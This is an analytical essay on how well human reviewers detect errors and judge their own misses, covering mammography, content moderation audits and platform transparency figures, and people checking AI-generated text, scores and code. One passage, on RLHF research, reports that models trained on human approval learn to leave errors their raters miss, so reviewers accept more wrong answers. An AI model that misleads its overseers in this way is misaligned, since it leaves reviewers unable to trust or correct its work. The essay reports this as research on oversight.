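How well an AI replaces a second reader depends partly on whether it misses the same cancers as the first. In Bergen, Moshina and colleagues ran an AI on the images of interval cancers, and it marked the right place in five of the eight cases that reviewers called obvious. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* reports a worse result for women who had had breast surgery or who had small markers left in the breast after a biopsy. The AI located only three of the 18 cancers that screening had missed. Both samples are small, and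 the second group is unusually difficult to screen.

Removing a second reader also removes a source of information about misses. During normal screening in the Norwegian programme, disagreements between radiologists revealed 697 cancers that one of them had missed. When a single radiologist clears an examination that the AI has not marked, no disagreement can reveal a missed cancer. The radiologist can learn of it only when the woman develops symptoms or returns for her next screening.

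## What do content moderation audits show about missed violations?

A platform that wants to know about the violations its content moderators miss has to search for them, because a forbidden post that a moderator allows usually just stays online, whereas a cancer that a radiologist misses may eventually cause symptoms.

Moderators see only a small part of what people post, mostly posts that users have reported or that a classifier, a program that estimates whether a post breaks a rule, has flagged. Software also removes many posts without human review. YouTube explains, for example, that its software takes down copies of videos that reviewers have already banned, while a person assesses many of its other flags. Drecksler (2026) reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them automatically. It had 3,738 moderators for the region, down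 from 6,354 in October 2024. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is also shifting more of its human review to language models, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026).

A violation can get through in two ways. Either the classifier doesn't flag it and nobody reports it, so no moderator sees it, or a moderator reviews it and wrongly allows it. Only the second is a human reviewer's miss, but most published figures either combine the two or cover only the software.

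### Why appeals don't reveal misses

People whose posts a platform wrongly removes have a reason to complain. Users have appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' own systems since the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, began to apply. The platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* reports that TikTok removed 175 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 and restored 8.4 million after further review. The restorations equal 4.8% of removals.

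The 30% covers only decisions that someone appealed, and the 4.8% leaves out mistakes that nobody challenged, so neither is a rate of wrongful removals. They are even less informative about misses, because a person who posts a forbidden video won't appeal a decision to leave it up, and a platform that removed nothing would have no removals to reverse.

People who report a post can appeal if the platform leaves it up, sometimes to an outside body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes of all kinds in the year to March 2026. It concluded that platforms were systematically failing to enforce their own hate speech rules (Davies, 2026). But an appeal can reveal a missed violation only if someone notices the post, reports it and persists after the platform refuses to remove it. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling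 and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) point out that people under-report many harms, and that some users don't report content they were looking for.

### Rechecking a moderator's decisions

The most direct check on a human moderator is a quality audit. The company samples her recent decisions, has a second person decide the same cases, and calculates how often the two agree.

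Suppose a moderator judges 1,000 flagged posts, of which 100 break the rules. She removes 60 of the 100 and leaves the other 940 posts up. An auditor who correctly rechecked all 1,000 would agree with her 96% of the time, although she missed 40% of the violations. An audit that sampled only her removals would find no errors. To find out how many violations she misses, the company has to sample the posts she left up and report those results separately.

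Even then, the audit measures whether a second moderator agrees with the first. If neither recognises an insult in an unfamiliar dialect, the audit counts the decision as correct. An auditor who can see the first decision may hesitate to contradict it, as some second readers of mammograms seem to. Rechecking the first moderator's decisions also can't reveal violations in posts she never reviewed.

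The EU does not require platforms to publish the results of such checks. Its reporting template, which the legal site Lexaris reproduces, requires accuracy figures for automated systems but makes information about human reviewers' accuracy optional.

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* reports that AI systems for detecting adult sexual solicitation caught more than twice as much violating content as people did, while making over 60% fewer mistakes. This is indirect evidence of how much people miss. If people and the AI systems checked the same posts, people found less than half of the violations. If the AI systems checked more posts, the comparison shows little about how carefully people looked.

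A company could use its quality audits to test whether moderators know how much they miss. This would take little extra work, because the company already has a second opinion on each sampled decision. It could ask moderators how sure they were of each decision, or what share of the violations they thought they had caught, and compare their answers with the auditor's decisions. Counting disagreements alone doesn't test whether moderators know how much they miss, and neither do the two other kinds of audit that platforms use.

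### Sampling what people saw

Prevalence sampling can find violations that both the software and the moderators missed. A company draws a random sample of views, has reviewers check whether the posts or videos shown broke its rules, and calculates the share of views that went to content that did. Google's *Transparency Report* describes this procedure for YouTube, which calls the result its "violative view rate". Meta calls its version "prevalence".

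Sampling views instead of uploads gives popular posts more weight. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (2019) describes both weightings formally. Each of *N* uploaded videos has a weight of 1/*N* when measuring prevalence among uploads, and a weight equal to its share of all views when measuring prevalence among views. If 1% of videos break the rules but attract one view in 10,000, the prevalence is 1% by uploads and 0.01% by views. A platform can therefore lower prevalence by views by showing suspicious videos to fewer people, without catching any more of them.

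When violations are rare, reviewers need a large random sample to estimate how common they are. If one view in 1,000 is of forbidden content, a random sample of 10,000 views will contain about ten, but could easily contain five or 15 by chance. Google's statisticians suggest "importance sampling", in which reviewers see more of the videos that a classifier rates as likely violations. The company then corrects for this by weighting the results, so that a video chosen at 50 times its normal rate counts for one-fiftieth as much. The estimate is right on average even if the classifier is poor, as long as every video has some chance of selection. But it becomes unstable if the classifier rates many violations as unlikely, because the sample will contain few of them and each will count heavily.

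Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives these recent figures:

| Share of views that went to forbidden content | Late 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% |
| Violent and graphic content, Instagram | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% |

YouTube (2021) reported that 0.16–0.18% of views on its platform were of content that violated its policies, down from 0.63–0.72% at the end of 2017. The NZ Herald reported that the company would not disclose the total number of views behind the percentage.

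These figures reflect misses, since every forbidden post in the sample stayed up long enough for somebody to see it. But like the residual error rate, they depend heavily on how much forbidden content there was to begin with. A prevalence of 0.1% means moderation prevented half the views of forbidden content if prevalence would otherwise have been 0.2%, and 95% of them if it would have been 2%. Prevalence can also rise even when moderators work as well as before. Meta, for example, attributes the increase in violent content to real-world events.

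Meta says it reduced the prevalence of nudity on Facebook by using language models to close gaps in enforcement. However, Meta also announced in March, in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), that it was using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. If similar models remove posts and label the sample used to measure prevalence, they may miss the same violations, and measured prevalence could then fall further than true prevalence. Having people label part of the sample without seeing the model's answers would help show whether this is happening.

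### The accuracy figures in EU reports

The DSA's new template looks more promising because it calls for platforms to report the recall, or detection rate, of their automated systems. It also calls for precision (the share of removals that were correct) and accuracy (the share of all decisions that were correct). *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected the first results, which cover the second half of 2025.

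The three figures also allow a rough estimate of the share of each platform's tested items that broke the rules. For every 100 violations, Facebook's reported recall and precision imply 48 misses and about two wrongful removals, or 50 errors. Its accuracy rounds to 100%, so errors can't have exceeded about 0.5% of the items, and violations, which were about twice as numerous, can't have exceeded about 1%. If *A* is accuracy, *P* precision and *R* recall, the share is (1 − *A*) / [(1 − *R*) + *R*(1 − *P*)/*P*]. The last column of the table gives rough results from this formula, assuming that all three figures describe the same decisions.

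| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations among tested items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 2% or less |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 75% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | No possible value |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
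| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |

The platforms seem to have measured different things. TikTok's figures are consistent only if nearly everything it tested broke the rules, yet it removes only about 0.5% of uploaded videos worldwide. Its recall is also 93.8%, the same as the share of all violating content that TikTok reported its automated systems acted on without human review, according to Social Media Today. So TikTok probably counted a violation as missed by the software only if a moderator caught it, and left out violations that nobody caught. If so, 93.8% is the software's share of the violations that were caught, and the true miss rate is unknown.

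YouTube's 0.15% is just as hard to take literally, because the company said in 2021 that automated flagging detected 94% of the violating content on the site. The new figure may count only violations that software removed without a person's help. Snapchat's figures contradict each other, since a system with the stated precision and recall would have an accuracy of at least 89%.

Facebook's 52% recall may be more informative than TikTok's 93.8%, because it seems to come from material in which violations were rare, as they are on the platform itself. Regulators who ranked platforms by recall could reward companies that didn't look for violations their systems had missed.

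The template's wording may be part of the reason. Platforms are asked to report recall "for automatically removed content", but nobody can calculate recall from removed content alone, because the missed violations are among the posts that stayed up. The reported figures also depend on definitions. TikTok (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy for its moderation systems in the first half of 2025, before the template applied. Six months later, the figure was 91.8%, probably because TikTok changed what it counted rather than because accuracy suddenly fell.

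The DSA also requires very large platforms to have independent audits. The auditors assess whether a platform meets its legal duties, which is different from re-reviewing a sample of its posts. KPMG (2026) finds that audit results are steadily improving but that content moderation and transparency reporting remain difficult. A favourable audit can confirm that a platform has a working complaints system and publishes the required figures without showing what share of violations the platform catches.

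### What Meta counts as a mistake

In January 2025, Meta announced changes meant to allow more speech and reduce mistakes, by which it meant wrongful enforcement. By the middle of the year, it had cut these mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide figures, which showed that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. By mid-2026, the figures were around 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram.

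Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes an audit in which reviewers take a sample of the content that Meta acted against and label each item as violating or not. Two people may label the same item, and a third settles any disagreement. The sample contains no posts that Meta left up, so it can't reveal any missed violations.

Meta's mistakes, like the missed cancers in the Taiwanese mammography study, look much rarer as a share of a larger total. About one in ten removals was wrong, but wrongful removals were less than 0.1% of everything people posted.

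A platform can reduce wrongful removals by removing less, but this would let more violations through. To check whether this happened, we would need to know how misses changed over the same period. Meta reported that the prevalence of violating content stayed steady in most areas. In the third quarter of 2025, it rose for nudity and violent content on both platforms and for bullying on Facebook, but Meta attributed this largely to changes in how reviewers labelled the samples. *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. Both could be right, because a comment that the campaigners consider hateful may not break Meta's rules.

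### When reviewers disagree about the rule

Content moderation has no test that can settle whether a joke is hateful or a photograph too revealing, the way a biopsy can usually settle whether a radiologist missed a cancer. Two moderators can notice the same details in a post and still disagree about whether it breaks the rule.

The reviewers who label the samples face the same difficulty, and their interpretation can change the results considerably. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of nudity rose by about half in the last quarter of 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta said the increase was only apparent, caused by changes in reviewer training and procedures that affected how people labelled the samples. Moderators could have made the same decisions about the same posts in both quarters and still appeared to miss far more violations in the second.

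Small labelling errors matter because violations are rare. Suppose ten of 10,000 sampled views are of forbidden content, and the labellers recognise all ten but also wrongly mark one in every 1,000 harmless views as a violation. They will report about 20 violations, twice the true number. A second labeller would catch many random errors, but not those made because both labellers misunderstand the rule in the same way.

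Companies also change the rules themselves. YouTube's violative view rate rose slightly because the company tightened its policy on online gambling in early 2025. Some videos that had been acceptable now counted as missed violations, even though detection had not become worse.

Moderators and auditors sometimes disagree about what a rule means, which makes it harder to test whether moderators know how much they miss. A moderator may be certain that a post is allowed when an auditor thinks it isn't. If she hadn't noticed a slur in the caption, her confidence was misplaced, like that of a code reviewer who overlooks a bug. But if she saw the slur and thought the rule permitted it because the writer was quoting someone, her certainty isn't evidence of whether she overlooks things. An auditor could often distinguish the two cases by pointing out the slur, without saying which decision is correct,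 and asking her to decide again. If she changes her answer, she probably overlooked the slur. Otherwise, they disagree about the rule, and the company should clarify it before counting the decision as a miss.

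## How well do people judge their own checking of language model output?

A growing share of reviewing work involves checking text, scores and code produced by language models. Some studies of this work count the errors that people miss, some record how sure people feel, and some do both, but researchers rarely ask reviewers to estimate what share of the errors they caught.

### Correcting an AI's score

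A reviewer can leave an error in place even when she has everything she needs to correct it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10 and a list of which of its five answers were correct. The suggestion was too harsh for exercises with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and too lenient for those with only one, which deserved a 2. The researchers said that the suggestion came either from a colleague or from an AI system, and the teachers then entered the grade they thought the work deserved.

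When the suggested grade was too harsh, the teachers' grades were on average 1.39 points from the fair grade if they thought the suggestion came from a colleague, and 1.59 points if they thought it came from an AI. Accepting the suggested 5 would have left them 3 points away, so both groups corrected only part of the error. Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label made the gap 22% larger, based on a regression that puts the difference at 0.30 points. The plain averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%. When the suggestion was too lenient, the label made no reliable difference.

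This experiment shows that people can fail to correct an error for reasons other than not seeing it. It measured corrections but not confidence, and it didn't test whether teachers could find errors themselves, because the list already identified the errors for them.

The teachers may have done this because they believed the AI was competent. In the researchers' analysis, beliefs about the AI's ability and responsibility account for more than half of the label's effect on harsh grades. But the teachers stated these beliefs after entering their grades, so some may have rated the AI as competent because they had just agreed with it. On average, they rated the AI less favourably than the colleague. If teachers told their school that they didn't trust an AI grader, the school might wrongly expect them to correct the AI's harsh grades more readily than a colleague's.

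Choosing the teachers who feel most confident with technology would not help either. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, teachers who described themselves as technologically confident were among the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade, as were younger teachers and those with postgraduate qualifications.

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested whether experts notice errors that nobody has pointed out. EduPanel is an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos themselves. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each one, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points to make them wrong, and used 26 of these in the analysis. They warned the experts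 that the AI could be wrong, but did not say that they had planted errors.

If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 counts as a catch, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly doubted 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught only 55% of the largest errors, where the planted score was at the opposite end of the scale from the AI's original score. They caught 40% of the planted scores that were too harsh and 51% of those that were too generous. With so few planted errors, this difference could be chance, but it is consistent with the Greek teachers' greater tolerance of harsh AI grades.

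If the experts checked 1,000 AI scores, 50 of them wrong, they would catch 22 errors and miss 28 at these rates. They would also doubt 95 correct scores, so only about one in five of their doubts would be justified.

The experts rarely changed their own scores, doing so in 21% of cases where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without revising their rating. But the experts had scored each video before they saw the AI's opinion, so an expert who disbelieved the AI had good reason to leave her own score alone. Many organisations use AI in systems where its score stands unless a person changes it. In such a system, an expert who doubted a wrong score but changed nothing would leave the error in place. Asking reviewers to record their own judgment first therefore protects them from the AI's influence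 and prevents an error they doubt from automatically becoming the final answer.

### Confidence when the AI is wrong

In three experiments, Shaw and Nave (2026) asked people how well they thought they had done overall, which neither of the experiments above did. Their paper, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, is about "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Participants solved seven reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer, and most could consult an AI assistant based on GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong one, with a confident explanation, to others.

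In the first experiment, with 359 people, participants consulted the assistant on about half of the problems. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 80% of the time. People without an assistant answered 46% of problems correctly. People with an assistant answered 71% correctly when it was right and 32% when it was wrong.

People with an assistant were also more confident, rating their confidence at 77 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 65 for those without. Their accuracy was about 51%, because the assistant was wrong about half the time. The assistant raised accuracy by about 5 points and confidence by 12. People with it were overconfident by 26 points and people without it by roughly 20, so most of the overconfidence was there without any AI. These gaps are rough, since someone who rates her confidence at 77 does not necessarily expect 77% of her answers to be right.

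Shaw and Nave have better evidence that people did not notice the assistant's mistakes. Some participants happened to get more wrong answers from the assistant than others did. Based on the accuracy figures, each extra wrong answer should have lowered a person's score by 5 to 6 percentage points. Confidence fell by about 1 point per extra wrong answer, which is not reliably different from zero.

In the third experiment, 450 people rated their confidence after each problem. They were no less confident when the assistant had the wrong answer than when it had the right one. But they could apparently tell to some degree which problems they had answered well, since each extra 10 points of confidence went with 22% higher odds of being right. If one answer had an even chance of being right, an answer given with 20 more points of confidence would have about a 60% chance.

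Haste doesn't seem to explain the results. A 30-second limit in the second experiment made people less accurate but did not reliably change how often they followed wrong advice. Motivation mattered more. When Shaw and Nave paid people for right answers and told them after each problem whether they had been right, the share of wrong advice that people rejected rose from 20% to 42%. Their confidence did not reliably change. People who rejected wrong advice did not always find the right answer. Across the three experiments, when people consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they gave a different wrong answer in 7% of cases.

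These participants were solving puzzles with help, not reviewing someone else's work, and the assistant's wrong answers were ones many people reach on their own. People probably find it harder to doubt an AI's answer when it matches their first guess than when it contains an unfamiliar mistake.

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to measuring how many errors people think they miss. In the study, 246 people worked on 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test and had to use ChatGPT at least once for each. Before and after the task, they estimated how many problems they would get right and how many ChatGPT would get right alone.

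| Problems solved, out of 20 | Estimate before | Estimate after | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person using ChatGPT | 16.0 | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| ChatGPT alone | 16.5 | 17.7 | 13.7 |

People thought they had got 3.5 of the 20 problems wrong when they had got 7 wrong, so they were unaware of about half of their errors. Their estimate after working through all the problems had barely changed from what they expected at the start.

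However, the table suggests that their main mistake may have been underestimating how often ChatGPT errs, rather than simply overrating their own checking. They overestimated ChatGPT by about as much as they overestimated themselves, and thought they had done slightly worse than it would have done alone. A person who thinks the machine rarely errs, and finds few errors, will conclude that few remain. Telling her the machine's true error rate might correct her estimate without helping her find any more mistakes.

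People's confidence in single answers fits their overall estimates. On a scale of 0 to 100, their confidence averaged 82 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones, or about 81 altogether, close to their overall estimate of 16.5 out of 20 (82.5%). They may have based the overall estimate on how sure they felt about each answer, as earlier laboratory research on global estimates suggests. If so, the two measures don't give a supervisor independent evidence.

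In a second study with 452 people, Fernandes and colleagues paid participants for accurate self-assessments and found the same pattern, so the overestimates were probably not just boasting. In the first study, people who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more (a correlation of 0.21).

### Can people tell which answers are wrong?

Fernandes's participants had only a slight sense of which of their answers were wrong. The area under the curve averaged 0.62, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, and was 0.5 or lower for 36 of the 246 participants.

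People do about as badly when they only have to judge the AI's answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The average area under the ROC curve was between 0.59 and 0.60 for each of three models. The probabilities that the models assigned internally to their answers, which users don't normally see, were better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with areas of 0.75 to 0.78.

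The explanations did not convey this information. People were more confident in an answer when it came with a long explanation, but they were no better at telling whether it was right. The area was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is A", a difference too small to be reliable.

Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the model's wording matched its internal confidence, so that its answers included "I am not sure" when its probability was low. In these cases, people's judgments were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones better, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, so they could learn that an answer was doubtful without knowing a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants who replaced the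 model's answer with their own were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Their doubts would have been more useful if they could have passed the question to an expert.

The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all long out of date, and the researchers deliberately included many questions that were hard for them. Newer work suggests that a model's confidence is still an imperfect guide to whether its answer is correct. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results and finds areas under the ROC curve mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In its example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time reduces its error rate to 5% by withholding its most doubtful answers, but this also discards more than half of its correct answers. Better wording could convey the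 model's confidence to reviewers, but many errors would still come with high confidence.

The experts who checked EduPanel did better, with an area of 0.77. They had already judged each video themselves, and the researchers had planted large errors that a viewer could verify from the video alone. Natural errors are often smaller, and checking them may take knowledge the reviewer lacks.

The most encouraging result concerns photographs. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026), 136 members of the public each judged 20 pictures, half of them AI-generated, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The pictures were like those that people submit in civil disputes, such as damaged cars and spoiled food. Participants missed 35% of the fakes and wrongly rejected 36% of the real photographs. But their accuracy rose from about 30% at a confidence of 2 to 82% at a confidence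 of 7, so these ratings would be very useful for deciding which judgments to recheck.

Tan and colleagues' own figures don't really support their description of this confidence as well calibrated. They treat a rating of 1 as a 50% chance of being right and a rating of 7 as certainty. By that scale, the average rating of 5.18 means that people were about 85% sure, but they were right 65% of the time. This matches the average gap of 0.20 that the researchers report between confidence and accuracy. When people said they were completely certain, they were wrong 18% of the time. People were more confident in the judgments that were more likely to be right, but their confidence was much too high overall.

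The mix of easy and hard fakes may also have improved the ranking. People spotted 93% of the images from one generator, but only about half of those from the two best, which is no better than guessing. People can be both confident and right about easy fakes. If every fake came from the best generator, confidence would probably predict accuracy less well. The analysis also combines "real" and "fake" judgments, so it doesn't show whether people were less sure about the fakes they mistook for real than about the real photographs.

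Time spent was a poor sign of accuracy. The fastest fifth of judgments took about 12 seconds and were right 72% of the time, while the slowest fifth took about two minutes and were right 61% of the time. People presumably took longer over pictures they couldn't work out. A manager therefore can't assume that a reviewer who spent two minutes on an item is more likely to be right about it.

The studies differ in what they measured:

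| | Misses | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Goulas and colleagues | Size of the error left in the grade | Not measured |
| Dong and colleagues | 56% of planted errors | Agreement with each AI score |
| Shaw and Nave | 80% of the wrong advice that people consulted in the first experiment | Overall in two experiments, each answer in the third |
| Fernandes and colleagues | 7 of 20 final answers wrong | Each answer, and the number right |
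| Steyvers and colleagues | Wrong final answers, for multiple-choice questions only | Chance that each AI answer was right |
| Tan and colleagues | 35% of fakes | Each judgment |

Fernandes and colleagues asked people how many of their final answers were right, not how many of ChatGPT's mistakes they had caught. ChatGPT alone got between six and seven answers wrong on average, and people using it ended with seven wrong answers. They may have corrected several of its mistakes and changed as many right answers to wrong ones, or they may have changed almost nothing. Someone could give the same estimate of their final score in either case, so the estimate doesn't show how many mistakes they thought they had caught.

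### Errors that read well

A report that a person wrote carelessly often has misspelled names and clumsy sentences, which make readers wonder whether the figures are wrong too. A language model can state a wrong figure in the same clear prose as a right one, so the quality of its writing doesn't help readers decide what to check more closely.

Polished writing used to be evidence of good thinking because the same person usually did both. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) points out that a novice's essay typically reads like a novice's work, but a novice using AI can produce something that looks like an expert's work without having an expert's competence. Good prose also affects how well readers think they understand it. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) cites older psychological research in which people became overconfident about material that felt fluent. A reviewer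 who follows an argument easily may mistake that ease for having checked it.

The software company Atlassian tested whether people miss more flaws when writing is polished. It asked 903 office workers to evaluate a proposal for reducing requests to an IT help desk. The proposal had two planted flaws. It included no plan for getting employees to use the new self-help site, and it measured success by visits to the site instead of requests to the help desk. Some people read a rough draft, and others read a version that an AI had tidied up. Readers of the tidied version were 22% less likely to point out the first flaw and 15% less likely to point out the second.

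They also spent 62% more time on it. A reader who spent longer on a document and found fewer flaws could easily conclude that the document was better. The company did not ask readers how many flaws they thought they had missed, so the study measured what they missed but not how well they could estimate it.

The tidy version's length, as well as its polish, may have hidden the flaws. Atlassian reports that people read the tidy version 31% more slowly, which isn't enough to explain 62% more time, so it must also have been longer. But the effect almost disappeared when the tidy version carried the label "Early Draft" and a request for feedback. Many readers could evidently see the flaws in polished text once they thought the work was unfinished and the author wanted criticism. Managers and people over 45 found about as many flaws in either version.

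Training can also make a language model's errors harder to see. In a common method, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of answer they rate highly. Raters mark down answers with errors they notice, but may reward answers with errors they miss. Training can therefore remove the errors that people would have caught and leave the others.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors and a reviewer would notice 60 of them, a detection rate of 60%. Training then removes 50 of the noticeable errors and none of the rest. The model now makes 50 errors, of which she notices 10. Her detection rate has fallen to 20%, although she is as skilled and careful as before, and she still misses 40 errors. She sees only the drop from 60 errors to 10, from which she could correctly conclude that the model has improved but might also wrongly conclude that it has become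 easier to oversee.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval, then had people judge the models' answers to reading-comprehension and programming questions under a time limit. After the training, people missed more errors. They accepted more of the wrong answers, although the models had not become better at the tasks. An evaluator's approval can therefore rise while accuracy stays the same. The study shows what training on approval can do, but it doesn't establish how often current models mislead their reviewers, because the models it tested are now old and developers have since used other training signals too, such as whether code passes its tests.

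### AI-written code

Tests catch many errors in code before a reviewer sees it, but they also remove a useful sign of trouble. If an AI system keeps revising its code until all the tests pass, any remaining errors are ones the tests can't detect. The reviewer then sees passing tests and code that looks competent.

In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis argues that people who review AI-generated code lose a check on their own understanding. A programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it to get far, and she learns what she hasn't understood when her changes fail. Someone who reviews an AI's change after it has passed the tests can approve it in the mistaken belief that she understands it, and nothing in the process will reveal her mistake.

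Spinellis connects this with the "illusion of explanatory depth". In the original research, students greatly overestimated how well they understood the workings of devices such as sewing machines and photocopiers. The illusion is stronger for explanations than for facts or procedures, and reviewing code depends heavily on explaining how its parts interact. A reviewer can test her understanding by predicting what the code will do with an unusual input and then running it.

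In *Cognitive Surrender*, Osmani (2026) applies Shaw and Nave's idea to programming. He describes the point at which programmers come to regard the AI's output as their own and feel there is nothing left to check. He thinks most software engineers reach this point without noticing.

Both are arguments by people who know programming well, and neither includes measurements. They give good reasons to expect that reviewers of AI-written code are too confident, but they don't show that reviewers are more confident with it than they were with colleagues' code. Shaw and Nave found that access to an AI raised confidence more than accuracy, but they used short puzzles with no tests to run. In a fair comparison, the same reviewers would check human-written and AI-written code with equally serious defects, then estimate what share of the defects they had found in each.

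AI can also help with reviewing. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI trained a model to write critiques of code and tested it partly on bugs people had deliberately inserted. The model caught more bugs than the people OpenAI paid to review code. It also reported problems that did not exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than the model did alone.

An AI critic can reduce the number of errors that people miss in the original work, but people then have to check the criticism too, and they can miss errors in it. Both happened in the EduPanel study. In one video about cell division, the AI pointed out that the narrator had put the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. They would not have discovered this miss through introspection. But the same experts failed to catch more than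 half of the errors that the researchers planted in the AI's own scores.

### How people say they check

People in experiments are asked to judge a model's output, but in ordinary use they decide for themselves whether to check it. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025, and 70% of them said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked its output at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did, and 24% said they rarely or never did.

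These reports describe people's habits but don't measure their confidence or the errors they missed. The pilots who remembered confirming an engine fire show that people can be wrong even about a check they think they have just made. People who say "I check" can also mean very different things. A quarter of those who answered said they compared the output with other sources, which can reveal a false statement even if it sounds convincing. Others read the output to see whether anything seemed wrong.

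Many people who didn't check had sensible reasons, such as using AI only for entertainment. Some said checking would defeat the purpose, and one wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." Others had checked at first and stopped once they trusted the answers. After that, they would learn of a mistake only if it caused a problem or looked obviously wrong.

About 11% said that they checked when an answer looked suspicious or absurd, or contradicted what they already knew. Kelley and colleagues warn that this approach fails when the only errors are hard to spot. It can also mislead people about how well they choose what to check. Suppose an assistant gives someone 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and 20 of the wrong ones look odd. If she checks every odd-looking answer and no others, she will find 20 errors and miss 30. Because every error she finds looked odd, her experience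 will seem to confirm that she can tell when an answer needs checking.

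## Does feedback or training improve people's estimates of their own misses?

Reviewers seldom find out what they missed, so an obvious remedy is to tell them. But feedback and training can have two different aims, to help reviewers catch more errors and to help them know how many they miss.

Suppose the reviewer who catches 30 of 50 errors thinks she catches 45. After a course, she catches 40 and thinks she catches 48. Her work has improved, but she expects two misses when there are ten. A different course might teach her only that she catches 60% of errors. She would still miss 20, but her manager could rely on her estimate and arrange a second check. Research on training reviewers has mostly measured how many errors they catch.

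### Teaching radiologists to find more

In *Educational interventions to improve screening mammography interpretation*, Geller, Bogart and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 119 American radiologists to a self-paced DVD, a one-day seminar with experts or a control group. Of these, 102 finished the trial. The DVD and the seminar used the same 40 mammograms, chosen to show the kinds of finding that radiologists had often missed or misread in an earlier test. After each answer, the DVD showed whether the answer was right, marked any important findings and explained them. The control group received only reports on their test results.

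The researchers scored the final test against two standards, whether each woman had cancer and whether three experts would have recalled her. The odds of spotting something the experts would have recalled rose 1.34 times as much in the DVD group as in the control group (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.81). The trial found no such gain for actual cancers, but only 15 of the 110 women in the final test had cancer, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement. When radiologists in the DVD group flagged something, they were more often right by both standards. Those who attended the seminar raised more false alarms than the control group.

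All of these results concern detection. Before the training, 50 of the 101 radiologists who rated their own skill called themselves above average or expert, and two said they were below average. The trial did not test whether the training made such ratings more accurate.

Trieu, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*, tried a quicker approach with 25 radiologists in Vietnam. The radiologists read 60 mammograms, and as soon as they finished, software showed them which cases they had got wrong. They then read 60 different mammograms. Their detection rate rose by 11%, but the share of healthy women they correctly cleared fell by 18.5%. They may have become more willing to flag things as well as better at spotting cancers. The study had no control group, the second set was harder, and the researchers didn't ask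 the radiologists how many cancers they thought they had missed.

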